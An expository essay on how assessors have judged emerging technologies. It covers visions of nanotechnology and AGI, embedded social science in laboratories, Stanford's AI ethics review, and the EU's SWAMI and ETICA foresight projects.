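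Grunwald concluded more generally that because nobody can observe the future, a statement about 2050 can draw only on today's knowledge, values and guesses. An assessor can study such a statement to learn what people now want and fear, and can trace how it affects budgets and opinions. His clearest example is the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in Germany, which was supposed to provide an almost endless supply of nuclear fuel. The project cost about seven billion Deutsche Marks and provoked years of conflict, but the completed reactor never produced electricity.

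Grunwald treats the assembler as a similar case. He credits it with considerable influence on the US nanotechnology program, on Joy and on the public debate, although no one had made progress toward building one. Its influence on Joy is clear from his article, but its influence on the program's funding is less certain. Grunwald relies partly on the phrase "atom by atom" as evidence. However, in 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman had already talked about arranging atoms one by one, and Clinton credited Feynman when announcing the program.

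This approach lets an assessor make well-founded claims about a plan that may never work. It is much less useful for deciding whether a laboratory needs stronger locks, because that depends on what the laboratory can actually make.

### "If and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought that ethicists were taking visions far too seriously. *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) summarizes his 2007 article "If and Then". In Nordmann's example, an ethicist supposes that devices connecting brains to computers might become common, then turns at once to what they would do to human nature. By the end, the ethicist is treating the devices as something that will happen, and a problem that depends on an unproven technology seems to need attention now.

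Nordmann objects partly on logical grounds and partly because ethicists have limited time and the public has limited patience, so concern about imaginary devices leaves less of both for existing ones. Ethicists who debate a promise also make it more credible, which helps the people who made it. Nordmann and Arie Rip recommended that ethicists discuss particular devices instead of whole fields, and start with a "reality check" on where a promise came from and who is responsible for it.

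The complaint about cost is persuasive for most technologies, because people can wait and correct the harms later. But a replicator that consumed the living world, as Joy feared, would leave nobody to correct anything. Even a small probability of such harm may deserve some attention. Joy still had to give reasons for thinking the probability was more than negligible, and his only reasons were those in the last two rows of the table.

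Grunwald replies that calling such visions irrelevant is misleading, because they affect funding and public opinion whether or not they are realistic. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't justify the practice Nordmann attacked, in which the ethicist accepts the vision and works out what would follow. Mehnert (2024), in *The Futures Circle*, uses Nordmann's if-then formula in a way that avoids this. Every such story has an "if", which gives the technology a function, and a "then", which gives it a social effect. An assessor can ask what each half is based on and who put them together.

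Nordmann himself later left room for judging plans. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he points out that roadmaps, reports and grant proposals are already "on the table". Anyone can judge whether their aims are desirable and which breakthroughs they assume, without deciding how likely they are to succeed. He thinks that staring at the future can make people less observant. He argues that policy makers and technology assessors missed the spread of fracking, an old idea, because they were so sure that the latest science and technology would decide the future energy mix.

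### Who supplies the facts?

Karafyllis (2009), in *Facts or Fiction?*, makes a different case against vision assessment. She first argues that governments were paying ethicists to assess nanotechnology before anyone had defined it, and that the more the ethicists wrote, the more it seemed to exist. Meanwhile, companies were selling unassessed cosmetics that used nanoparticles to carry vitamins into the skin.

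Her second argument is about the method's sources. The assessors draw on the media and on interviews with experts, and much of this material is what she calls pop science, a mixture of research and popular writing that makes it hard to tell findings from hopes. Scientists and journalists both have an incentive to promote their work. The assessors also assume that they are studying a "future technology", though people may not want it or be able to afford it.

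According to Karafyllis, politicians in the mid-1990s had come to see technology assessment as too critical and as a brake on progress. Assessors responded with scenarios, which were milder, and she regards vision assessment as a descendant of these scenarios. In the older energy scenarios, at least, different people supplied the facts and invented the futures. She also objects that vision assessors select and combine other people's values without stating their own, so nobody can hold them responsible for the result. She thinks the method tries to judge whether a technology is desirable "without sound knowledge about feasibility".

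Assessors can meet some of these criticisms by changing how they work. They can state their values, and Schneider's guide now lists its criteria openly and asks which groups the debate leaves out. The point about feasibility is harder to meet, because an assessor can show that a promoter's claim is self-interested without showing that it is false. The cosmetics example also matters, because toxicologists could have tested that hazard while philosophers were discussing replicators.

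### Plausibility as a weaker test

Assessors can ask whether a vision is plausible even if nobody can put a probability on it. Lucivero and colleagues agree with Nordmann that ethicists should examine the quality of promises, but they think a check on technical feasibility covers only part of a promise. Their example is a chip for testing sperm at home. Its developers at a Dutch university made claims about technology, use and desirability, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. They claimed that the chip could count cells by changes in electrical resistance, that men would do the test at home and hear the results from a gynecologist, and that the chip would be desirable because it would make testing less awkward and more reliable.

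Lucivero and colleagues add that promoters are usually too imaginative about what a technology will do, yet assume that people's values will stay the same, when the technology itself may change those values.

Lucivero and colleagues call a claim "plausible" when a particular audience finds it credible. They recommend looking at how a speaker wins that credibility, and comparing what scientists tell the public with what they tell colleagues in the laboratory. Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* describes a more technical test. Her group at Arizona State University wrote ten short descriptions of future products, including a brain chip that feeds information to its user during rest and a prison without bars, in which a radio signal releases a drug inside anyone who leaves. Scientists met in small groups to look for glaring technical errors. They suggested search terms, which colleagues at Georgia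 Tech ran against 4,700 publications to see whether anyone was working on parts of the products. The scientists also worked backward from each product to the research it would need, with estimated dates.

These checks can expose nonsense and reveal missing steps, but they can't show that a product will work, since many people publish on problems that nobody solves. Selin's group also had trouble recruiting scientists, and most who came already knew the center or had worked on science policy. She acknowledges that the procedure may look deficient as science but argues that it is better than the usual alternative, in which one expert predicts what more money for their own field will do.

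Another weakness of the plausibility test is that it is less reliable for long stories, such as the one that runs from a molecular tool to the end of life on Earth, than for single steps. The first claim in the table was already true in 2000. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other three had a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it. An audience that considered them one at a time would find each more likely than not, but the chance of all three would be about 22%. For a story with ten such steps, it would be 0.6%. Nordmann has a related worry about judging what could plausibly happen inside a future world that is itself only more or less plausible.

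### What became of the assembler

The best-known dispute over feasibility was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. He said that the fingers would not fit and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He wanted machines that would bring molecules together in the right positions, much as enzymes already do.

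Drexler and Smalley continued their debate in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make, and asked what would replace the water. Drexler said that his machines would work without a solvent, moving molecules mechanically as a factory moves parts. Smalley thought this was no longer chemistry and accused Drexler of frightening children.

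Smalley gave good reasons to doubt some ways of building a molecular assembler, and Drexler gave reasons to think that physics allows others, but neither had an experiment that settled the question. Grunwald therefore goes too far in writing that Smalley proved the assembler infeasible. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually be able to do, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

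By then Drexler had changed his mind about the danger. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. A factory could stay in one place, depend on special raw materials and be unable to evolve. A runaway replicator would be difficult to design and useless to a manufacturer, so they thought an accident was unlikely and worried more about deliberate misuse, especially in weapons. Drexler still believed that people could build the technology, but he had dropped the warning about runaway replicators that Joy made famous.

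The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology in 2003, after newspapers had begun writing about gray goo. Their report of July 2004 found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and concentrated on particles and fibers that companies were already making. A substance can become more toxic as its particles get smaller, because they have more surface for their weight and can reach new parts of the body. The two academies recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as hazardous until tests showed otherwise. The academies also wanted regulators to assess these materials as new substances, and an independent committee to review their safety before companies used them in consumer products.

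This reasoning relied on what doctors already knew about the effects of asbestos fibers and fine soot on lungs, rather than on a vision of the future. Carbon nanotubes can be long, thin and durable like asbestos. In 2008, a team led from Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long ones caused inflammation and scarring similar to those from long asbestos fibers, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014, experts convened by the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on animal studies, and found too little evidence to classify the rest. Smalley, the chemist who had dismissed the hazard of molecular assemblers, had co-founded a company to make nanotubes, whose hazards could be tested.

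As of late 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. That counts against any expectation that one was close, but Drexler and Joy gave few dates that anyone could check. The academies did better because they made a limited claim about hazards and said how to test it. Toxicologists found the hazard, while vision assessment explained why the assembler got so much attention. The British government accepted much of the academies' case in 2005 but declined to set up the dedicated research center they wanted, and in 2007 its own science advisers complained that it was still spending too little on toxicology.

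### Visions of artificial general intelligence

The same arguments have returned over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue, much like Nordmann, that extreme hopes and fears about superintelligence weaken the governance of AI, though they say they also take long-term risks seriously. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes the statements of AGI's leading promoters as "deep hype", meaning long-running overpromising that relies on uncertainty.

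*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) comes closest to a vision assessment. It compares three manifestos on four dimensions, including the future that each writer considers good. One comes from people who fear that AGI will cause a catastrophe, one from "accelerationists" who see regulation as a threat to innovation, and one from scholars who reject both futures and emphasize present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. The comparison is useful because it treats the critics as having their own vision, as a vision assessor in 2000 should have treated Joy. But one manifesto is weak evidence about a whole movement. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) looks more closely at essays from OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that they build their visions of AGI in much the same way because the two companies are in similar positions.

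*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a short paper by the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, also attempts the feasibility step. It examines who defines AGI and why, and finds that companies' definitions mostly serve marketing. It then compares three routes to AGI: larger models, combinations of neural networks with symbolic logic, and new ways of learning modeled on biology. The analysis of interests is still useful, but the feasibility judgments have aged badly. One contributor wrote in September 2025 that AI systems do not think logically and fail when they meet something new, but by late 2026 such systems had proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades.

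## The US nanotechnology program and assessment during research

Vision assessors study what people say about a technology, but the US science policy scholars David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz wanted assessors to work with the researchers developing it. The federal government was spending more than $400 million on nanotechnology in fiscal 2001 and promising sweeping benefits, while Bill Joy was warning of disaster. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) argued that the country could act without first deciding who was right. Social scientists could join the research from the start, and their findings could change it while that was still easy.

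### Acting without a forecast

Guston and Sarewitz thought that prediction would always fall short, but people often prepare sensibly for things they cannot predict. Nobody can forecast a particular hurricane far ahead, yet building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. The Federal Reserve changes interest rates in small steps and watches what happens. Researchers and funders could likewise make small, informed decisions, monitor the results and adjust. Collingridge had given similar advice, though he put more weight than they did on choosing technologies that are easy to correct and less on noticing problems early.

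Guston and Sarewitz's examples are easier than nanotechnology. Engineers write building codes using long records of past storms, and central bankers get new economic figures every month. With a new material, people may not know what to monitor, and an illness may take decades to appear. Assessors would need other ways to learn what might go wrong. Guston and Sarewitz proposed four kinds of work that would run at the same time and inform one another.

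Historical case studies would suggest how people might respond to a new technology. Guston and Sarewitz gave the example of artificial cells that live on light and might deliver drugs or clean up pollution. An assessor could compare them with prosthetics, organ transplants and other medical implants, or with genetically modified organisms, which the public had received differently in medicine and in farming. The choice matters because implants raise questions about patient safety, and modified crops about release into the environment. Guston and Sarewitz acknowledged that the method depends on finding the right analogy, and they used past cases only to suggest hypotheses.

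Assessors would also map the research, using text mining, publication counts and interviews to find out who was working on what. A count in 1995 had found many kinds of researchers in nanotechnology but little exchange between some of the groups. Assessors would ask the researchers to criticize the maps, then use the maps to find gaps and choose laboratories to work with.

They would follow media coverage and survey the public as opinions formed, under the heading "communication and early warning". The example was artificial zeolites, crystals with tiny pores that chemists might design to trap particular pollutants. Someone could release the crystals into dirty air to filter it, but people would breathe them in. Surveys could reveal that worry before anyone had invested heavily in the product, though toxicologists would still have to determine whether the crystals were harmful.

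The remaining work, "technology assessment and choice", would bring all this into discussions between researchers and the public. Assessors would first write a scenario, S, of where a laboratory's work might lead. Researchers and lay people would discuss it and develop alternatives, S′ and S″. The researchers would talk these over with colleagues and might then choose different questions, applications or customers. The assessors would use interviews and diaries to track what everyone did, and would check whether the research was moving toward S′ or S″ instead of S. As an invented example, in S zeolite crystals might float freely, in S′ manufacturers might fix them inside a filter, and in S″ they might dissolve harmlessly in the lungs.

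Guston and Sarewitz predicted that such discussions would lead researchers to pursue the desirable effects and reduce the undesirable ones. They called this a testable hypothesis, but their procedure would not test it well, because laboratories also change direction for other reasons, such as failed experiments and new grants. Suppose assessors work with 20 laboratories and 10 of them move toward an alternative scenario. If 8 would have done so anyway, the assessment accounts for only 2. To estimate how many would have moved anyway, the assessors would need similar laboratories they had not worked with, and the proposal did not include any.

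Much of the proposal came from constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers had developed in the 1980s and 1990s. That method included early, controlled trials of a technology. Guston and Sarewitz left out the trials because they wanted to start earlier, while researchers were still producing the basic knowledge. They added historical comparisons and surveys that tracked how opinions changed.

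They acknowledged that nanotechnology research was already too large and varied for any single assessment, so they recommended pilot projects and expected broad acceptance to take decades. It was also hard to decide who should take part when nobody knew who would gain or lose. The public usually becomes concerned after a product is on sale, and earlier discussions might seem too abstract to attract anyone. They suggested choosing topics that resembled existing controversies and, if necessary, paying people to come. They also wanted pilots that were likely to succeed, which makes sense for winning support but makes the results a poor guide to how the method would work elsewhere.

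### The center in Arizona

In 2003 Congress passed a law requiring the nanotechnology program to integrate research on societal concerns with the technical work, but this was not the law's main emphasis. In *Legislating the Laboratory?*, Phelps and Fisher classify seven of the law's eleven program activities as technical and divide the rest between promotion and precaution.

The National Science Foundation founded the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University in 2005, with Guston in charge. It gave the center $6.2 million for the first five years and, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*, $6.5 million for the next five. Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* put the first round of grants for all research on nanotechnology's societal impact at $14.3 million over five years, alongside a national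 nanotechnology program that cost $1 billion a year. The grants equaled about 0.3% of the program's spending. Sarewitz later suggested that perhaps 2% would be appropriate.

The center described its aim as anticipatory governance, meaning the ability to guide a technology early without first having to predict its future. It pursued this through foresight, public engagement and the "integration" of both into laboratory work. Selin's workshops on plausible products were part of the foresight. Staff from Arizona State, Georgia Tech and the University of Wisconsin–Madison took part, according to CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* (2012). They spent much of the first two years finding partners and winning their trust. They also taught courses with scientists, held science cafes and supplied ideas to a national network of museums. The network used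 those ideas in many of its educational products, according to Ash in *Partner Highlight*.

The center's largest public event was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008. Lay people met at six sites around the country and spent a month discussing technologies that might enhance human abilities. They called for effective regulation, better public information and fair access. Almost all were optimistic about the new technologies before and after the forum, but by the end they had more doubts about safety, fairness and economic effects. The forum shows that people with no technical background can take part in such a discussion and change their views, which answers one of the worries about participation. However, its recorded effect was on participants' opinions, not on what any laboratory did.

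### Social scientists in the laboratory

The center's best evidence about research decisions comes from the work of Erik Fisher, who had developed a method called midstream modulation during a 33-month study of a laboratory. "Midstream" is the period after funders approve the research and before a product reaches the market. A social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory, usually for 12 weeks, and meets researchers regularly to discuss the decisions they are making. Together they list the researcher's alternatives and the considerations that bear on the choice. The visitor also reports observations to the group. Fisher thought that researchers who noticed the social side of their everyday decisions would begin to take more of it into account.

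Fisher then organized a larger trial, Socio-Technical Integration Research. Fisher and Guston (2012) report in *STIR* that ten doctoral students each joined two comparable laboratories in different places, making 20 studies in ten countries.

Many of the reported effects were on researchers' awareness. Researchers often began by denying that they made decisions. One laboratory director told a student, "We don't really make decisions around here", and a researcher in the same study later exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" Another researcher said that there were no politics in his laboratory, then looked at a diagram of his own project and began pointing them out.

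Some people also changed their practices. After one student asked critical questions about safety, several members of a laboratory went back to wearing lab coats. A researcher in another laboratory described a discussion of waste disposal as "a waste of time", but soon afterward he stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal trash and called a meeting about whether to treat them as hazardous. The group could not settle the question. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. In Britain, a researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates and had found nothing in the wet part of the cycle. After the idea of looking at the dry part came up in a session with the visiting student, he tried it and got much more revealing results.

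The detergent study is the clearest example of a change in research, and it changed the next experiment rather than the purpose of the work. The other changes mostly concerned safety and communication. They were easy to make and probably useful, especially the change in waste disposal, but they fell far short of choosing S′ over S. The closest case came when a philosopher, Federica Lucivero, told an American laboratory that it was using two contradictory visions to justify its research. The director accepted that there might be a tension and suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda.

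It is also hard to know how much of the change the visitors caused. One person who went back to wearing a lab coat had already been thinking about it. Both laboratories in each pair had a visitor, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened without one. The students who tried to bring about changes also recorded them. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had "stuck", and thought these were the ones connected with a student's own reasons for doing the research.

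Other social scientists doubted that visitors could change much. Viseu (2015), who spent three years as the in-house social scientist at Cornell University's nanotechnology facility, argues in *Caring for Nanotechnology* that the arrangement reinforced the existing boundaries between disciplines and left the natural scientists with more money and power. Research on genetically modified plants did change direction, but the sociologist Brian Wynne attributes this mainly to public controversy from about 1996 to 2004, during which protesters destroyed field trials, and much less to social scientists who took part in the research.

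Fisher and Guston helped to write *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering communities* (Radetz, Reinsborough et al., 2019), which assesses the Arizona center. It considers whether engaged social science makes researchers more reflective and more responsive to society. Those are reasonable aims, but a laboratory can become more reflective and still do the same experiments. The center's federal funding had ended a few years before the assessment. In a later workshop summary, the federal nanotechnology program (NNI) still saw room to "expand and strengthen" its attention to societal questions.

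### Measuring the effect of Dutch workshops

The Dutch researcher Rutger van Merkerk collected better numbers on the gap between thinking differently and acting differently. His *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (2007) studied lab-on-a-chip technology, which guides fluids through tiny channels to carry out chemical or medical tests. Between May 2005 and February 2006, he gave scientists, companies, health professionals and others information about the field, interviewed them to build 54 personal scenarios of its future, and brought participants together in four workshops. Two workshops were for insiders, mainly scientists and businesses, and two also included outsiders such as health insurers. He asked participants for their reactions straight away and interviewed them again two months later.

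| When | What participants reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the workshop | Interested in follow-up activities | 98% |
| Right after the workshop | Expected it to affect their work | More than 70% |
| Two months later | Had changed their scenario, at least in details | 85% |
| Two months later | Took more people and factors into account | 75% |
| Two months later | Saw collaboration differently | About 50% |
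| Two months later | Had started something new as a result | A few people |

One scientist went home on the train "full of plans" to change his research and write new proposals, but did neither once he was back in the laboratory. Van Merkerk suggests that ordinary pressures resume as soon as people return to work, and that some participants could act only when their current projects ended. Two months may therefore have been too short. More than a year later, a professor who had taken part said a company from his group was now working with a health insurer, though van Merkerk does not count this as a direct effect of the workshops.

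The 85% figure is a generous measure of learning, because a change of detail was enough to count. Van Merkerk also compared the workshops only with one another, and people who attended none might have learned a good deal in the same months. He found that mixed groups had more efficient discussions, because someone in the room could usually say what an insurer or a doctor would think. He recommended letting mixed groups choose issues from a list instead of debating one participant's scenario. But he tried each combination of group and format only once, so the differences may have come from who happened to attend.

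### Reviewing AI proposals at Stanford

In 2020 Stanford University began an experiment in which its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) releases certain research grants only after an Ethics and Society Review is complete. Applicants must submit a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. After the usual scientific review, a panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology reads the statement and may ask for changes. University ethics boards in the United States generally don't cover risks to society, because their role is to protect the people who take part in a study.

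Bernstein, Levi and colleagues evaluated the first year, in which the panel considered 41 proposals (*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021). The panel asked for a response from all 6 large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. It asked one team developing AI tutors whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether a system that learned to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups of students.

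At first, applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely. The review was meant to reduce harms, not to play them down, so its organizers began to require specific precautions. Precautions are also easier to check, since a panel can find out later whether a team kept its promises. Some promises were weaker than others. A team that planned to detect stress in office workers could offer little protection against oppressive employers using the finished product, but the panel accepted its promise to explain its privacy protections in all its papers.

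In a survey answered by researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects, 58% of respondents said that the review had influenced their project's design. In interviews, however, only 4 of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change. One of them was thinking of rebuilding the research around privacy, a bigger change of direction than any in Fisher's laboratories. Another 6 were at too early a stage to say but expected some influence. One researcher had already collected the data that the panel was worried about, so even a review before funding can come too late.

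Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied because of the review. They also had no comparison group. Outside experts could do better by grading the original and final plans without knowing which was which, and by comparing them with plans from a similar program that had no review.

Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These figures count the risks identified and don't show how many the review reduced. In one case described in the letter, researchers who wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realized that someone could use their program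 to design poisons. They consulted officials and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the review for help. Its staff developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

### Companies that pay for their own research

The Stanford review shows that a funder can routinely examine AI proposals and that researchers will tolerate it. Everyone in the first survey was willing to go through it again, though some only if they had to. But the university panel's power comes from withholding grants, so it has none over the companies that develop the most capable AI models, which pay for their own research.

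Commercial secrecy does not rule out Fisher's approach altogether. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, applied it in industrial biotechnology, and Phelps and Fisher studied a nanomaterials company. An AI company could invite social scientists in on similar terms, and they would have plenty to discuss because its researchers make many small decisions about data, tests and goals. But the visitors would face a stronger version of the problem Viseu describes, because the company would control what they saw and perhaps what they could publish. Outside reviewers have examined some AI companies' safety measures, but that is a different task from questioning research choices while the research is under way.

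Secrecy would weaken other parts of the 2002 proposal more. Publication counts reveal little about a company that rarely publishes, and citizens cannot propose an alternative to a research plan they have never seen. Surveys of public concern would still work because they don't require access to the laboratory.

A company could copy the Stanford arrangement by requiring a review before it gives a large project its share of computing power. Its own staff could run the review, but they would be judging projects that their employer wanted to succeed. Outsiders would be more independent if the company agreed beforehand that they could delay a project and publish their reasons, with trade secrets removed. The company would lose some speed and some control over its reputation, which would put it at a disadvantage to competitors that refused the same terms. A law that applied to all of them would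 remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

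## European computing programs read through their funding documents

Public funders have to publish much of what they want so that researchers can apply for the money, while companies can keep their research plans secret. In the 2000s the European Union paid for two projects that used such published material to work out the risks of computing systems that mostly didn't exist yet. SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence) started in 2005. Its researchers took EU planners' optimistic stories about future technology and wrote darker ones. ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications, where ICT is information and communication technology) started in 2009 and searched official documents for the technologies that governments and research institutes expected.

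### Life in 2010, as imagined in 2001

In 1999 the Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG), which advised the European Commission, set out an idea it called ambient intelligence. Computers would be hidden in furniture, clothes, roads and paint, and would recognize the people around them and respond to their needs without much instruction. The Commission built the idea into its research programs for 2000 and 2001, and ISTAG then commissioned stories about ordinary life in 2010 to help decide what the EU should fund next. In *Slow food, slow growth, slow ICT*, Burgelman recalls working on the stories and says European policy makers wanted a vision that went beyond the American one, which was mainly about infrastructure.

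*Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) contains four stories that 35 experts helped develop. In one, a businesswoman walks through immigration while a device on her wrist handles the identity checks. In another, a commuter finds a shared car by voice command and gets an alert about a wine she likes.

The story closest to a plan for an AI system is about Dimitrios, who is 32 and works for a food company. He wears a "Digital Me", or D-Me, in his clothes or his body. While he has coffee with colleagues, it answers his calls in the callers' languages, imitating his voice and accent. When his wife calls, the D-Me tries to negotiate a delay, then decides that the call is urgent enough to interrupt him. An older man has left home without his heart medicine, and the man's D-Me asks for help. Dimitrios takes the same drugs, so his D-Me sends a list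 of nearby pharmacies and alternative medicines, but withholds his name.

A reader can find weak points here without technical knowledge. It isn't clear whether Dimitrios's wife knows she is talking to software. The D-Me draws on his medical history to help a stranger. It also still relies on his initial settings, which he meant to update but never did.

Ducatel and colleagues wrote that the stories described plausible futures and were not predictions. They warned that such systems could easily end up controlling their users, so they wanted an "off-switch" within reach of ordinary people. They also called for precautionary research on privacy, control and social cohesion. Their list of possible business models gave one line to "free" services paid for by advertising, a model that turned out to matter more than most of the technology.

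Times Higher Education (2002) reported that the British advisory service for applicants to the EU's computing program was publicizing the stories. An applicant who read about Dimitrios could see what kind of proposal the funder might like.

### How SWAMI wrote a dark scenario

SWAMI ran for 18 months from February 2005 and had five partners, according to *The dark side of ambient intelligence*. One was the Commission's institute in Seville, which had developed the 2001 stories, so some of the criticism came from an institution close to the original plan. By the time SWAMI reported, Europe had spent hundreds of millions of euros on ambient intelligence research, as CORDIS's *Personal data protection vital to future civil liberties* notes.

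The researchers reviewed existing projects and scenarios and found that most described marvels and paid little attention to drawbacks. They discussed the main threats with outside experts and then wrote four stories of their own. *Dark scenarios* (2010), a chapter in a book that David Wright and colleagues edited, explains how they kept the stories from becoming far-fetched. They did a "technology check" to see whether the devices were probable and a "reality check" to find press reports of similar events. They then analyzed each story in a fixed order, covering the technologies, their uses, the motives behind them, the problems and the law.

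One story is about the Data Mining Corporation, a fictional company based in Miami with a large office in London. It gathers data about people from hundreds of sources and sells the combined profiles to insurers, shops, police forces and intelligence agencies. At a board meeting in 2017, the head of security reports that three employees in London have copied about 16 million records and vanished. They had flown to Costa Rica, which had no sensor network to track them. The head of media relations wants to keep the theft quiet because the company plans to list its shares in Tokyo. Two years later the case is in court. The *Financial Times* has traced a wave of fraud and blackmail to the theft, the US government has rescued the company on grounds of national security, and its president has left with $100 million.

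The technologies include fingerprint and iris readers, radio tags in products, sensors in homes and cars, and software that predicts behavior from past behavior. Employees have to carry location implants. Most of the commercial details came from 2005. The researchers cited real data brokers such as Acxiom and ChoicePoint, and took the $100 price of a stolen identity from a newspaper report on the trade in credit card numbers.

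The analysis found that the main weak point was the company's idea of security. Its defenses kept outsiders out but did little to stop its own staff from leaving with the data. No single employee had full access, but three with access to different parts could combine them. The analysis also found that so many agencies depended on the company that the government could not let it fail, and that most of the people in its files had never heard of it. Immigration officers distrusted visitors from poor countries because those countries had no sensor networks to produce data about them.

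The researchers compared the story with the law in force when they wrote. The EU's 1995 data protection directive covered companies based elsewhere if they used equipment in Europe, unless the equipment only passed data through. The Data Mining Corporation could try to claim this exception for its London computers. Transfers to the United States relied on an agreement called Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow privacy principles, but critics doubted that anyone enforced the promises. The directive did not cover anonymous data, so the corporation could build profiles of groups without following it if other companies removed the names first. The researchers thought that courts would probably reject round-the-clock tracking of employees, mainly because it was disproportionate. They added that people who must accept an implant to get a job have arguably not consented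 to it freely.

As safeguards, SWAMI recommended that every publicly funded project assess its effects on privacy and that designers build data protection into new systems, and it said new laws would probably be needed too. The researchers could not say how likely the theft was, and their method could not be used to find out, but it did show which protections would fail if someone attempted it.

### The privacy harms arrived by phone

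On July 29, 2017, the American credit bureau Equifax discovered that intruders had been copying its files. It told the public in September. The thieves had taken data on about 147 million Americans and many people in Britain. The chief executive left within weeks, with shares and other benefits reportedly worth up to $90 million. The company later agreed to pay at least $575 million in a settlement.

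The match with SWAMI's year is a coincidence, but not all of the resemblance is luck. SWAMI correctly anticipated the type of company, one that holds files on people who are not its customers, and its delay in telling them about the theft. It was wrong about the thieves, who were outsiders using a known software flaw that Equifax had failed to fix. It was also wrong about the source of the data, which came from lenders and other businesses rather than from sensors in homes and cars.

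Profiling followed a similar course. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, by Facebook's later estimate. The data was collected through a personality quiz, which didn't require an intelligent room. In the Dimitrios scenario for 2010, few people still carried mobile phones because public places had enough screens for everyone. In fact, smartphones were spreading fast by then. A phone has a camera, a microphone and a location sensor, and its owner pays for it and takes it everywhere, so companies could collect far more data by offering free apps than by wiring buildings.

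Research on the buildings had gone slowly. *AmI Innovation Narrative* quotes a 2010 review by José and colleagues, who found that researchers still spent much of their effort developing the systems that the scenarios required, often from scratch.

The mistake about which devices would collect the data did not matter much to lawmakers, because a law on personal data can apply to a phone as well as to sensors in a wall. It mattered more to engineers, because better protection for the radio tag in a blouse, which burglars read in another of SWAMI's stories, does not stop an app from selling its users' locations.

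The criticism of Safe Harbour held up well. The EU's highest court struck the agreement down in 2015, mainly because American intelligence agencies could access the data. However, SWAMI's foresight about data brokers came partly from the news, since ChoicePoint had sold personal data to criminals before the researchers wrote their story. The researchers saw that this known harm would grow as more data became available. That is easier than discovering a new harm, but it was still worth doing when planners were describing mostly benefits.

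SWAMI's influence is hard to judge. Wright co-edited a book on privacy impact assessments in 2012, and since 2018 EU law has required organizations to do a similar assessment before processing personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. But Canada and other countries were using such assessments before SWAMI began, so SWAMI was at most one influence among several.

### ETICA's list of eleven

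SWAMI began with one technology, but ETICA, which ran from April 2009 to May 2011 according to its website, first had to decide which technologies to examine. Its researchers read documents from governments and funders to learn what officials wanted, and papers from research institutions to learn what specialists thought they could build. ETICA's *Final Report Summary* explains that these two groups together had considerable power to make their visions come true. The researchers looked 10 to 15 years ahead, assuming that any technology in wide use by then must already be in early research.

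*Emerging technologies report* (Ikonen, Kanerva and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team read the documents, using a method they called discourse analysis. The team worked in a shared online database, where readers entered their findings in a common grid. The grid separated broad technologies from particular applications and devices, and recorded what each was supposed to do and the concerns that the documents raised.

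This produced more than 100 technologies. The team then grouped them into 11 broad systems that could change how people deal with the world: affective computing (machines that recognize or express emotion), ambient intelligence, artificial intelligence, bioelectronics, cloud computing, the future internet, human-machine symbiosis, neuroelectronics, quantum computing, robotics, and virtual or augmented reality. They checked the list with focus groups, a survey of project leaders and an expert assessment.

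A team at Delft University of Technology next collected the ethical issues that scholars or experts had described for each of the 11 technologies. This kept the team's own opinions out of the list but limited it to problems that somebody had already noticed. They found plenty of writing on AI and robotics and almost none on quantum computing or bioelectronics. Privacy and autonomy came up for most of the technologies.

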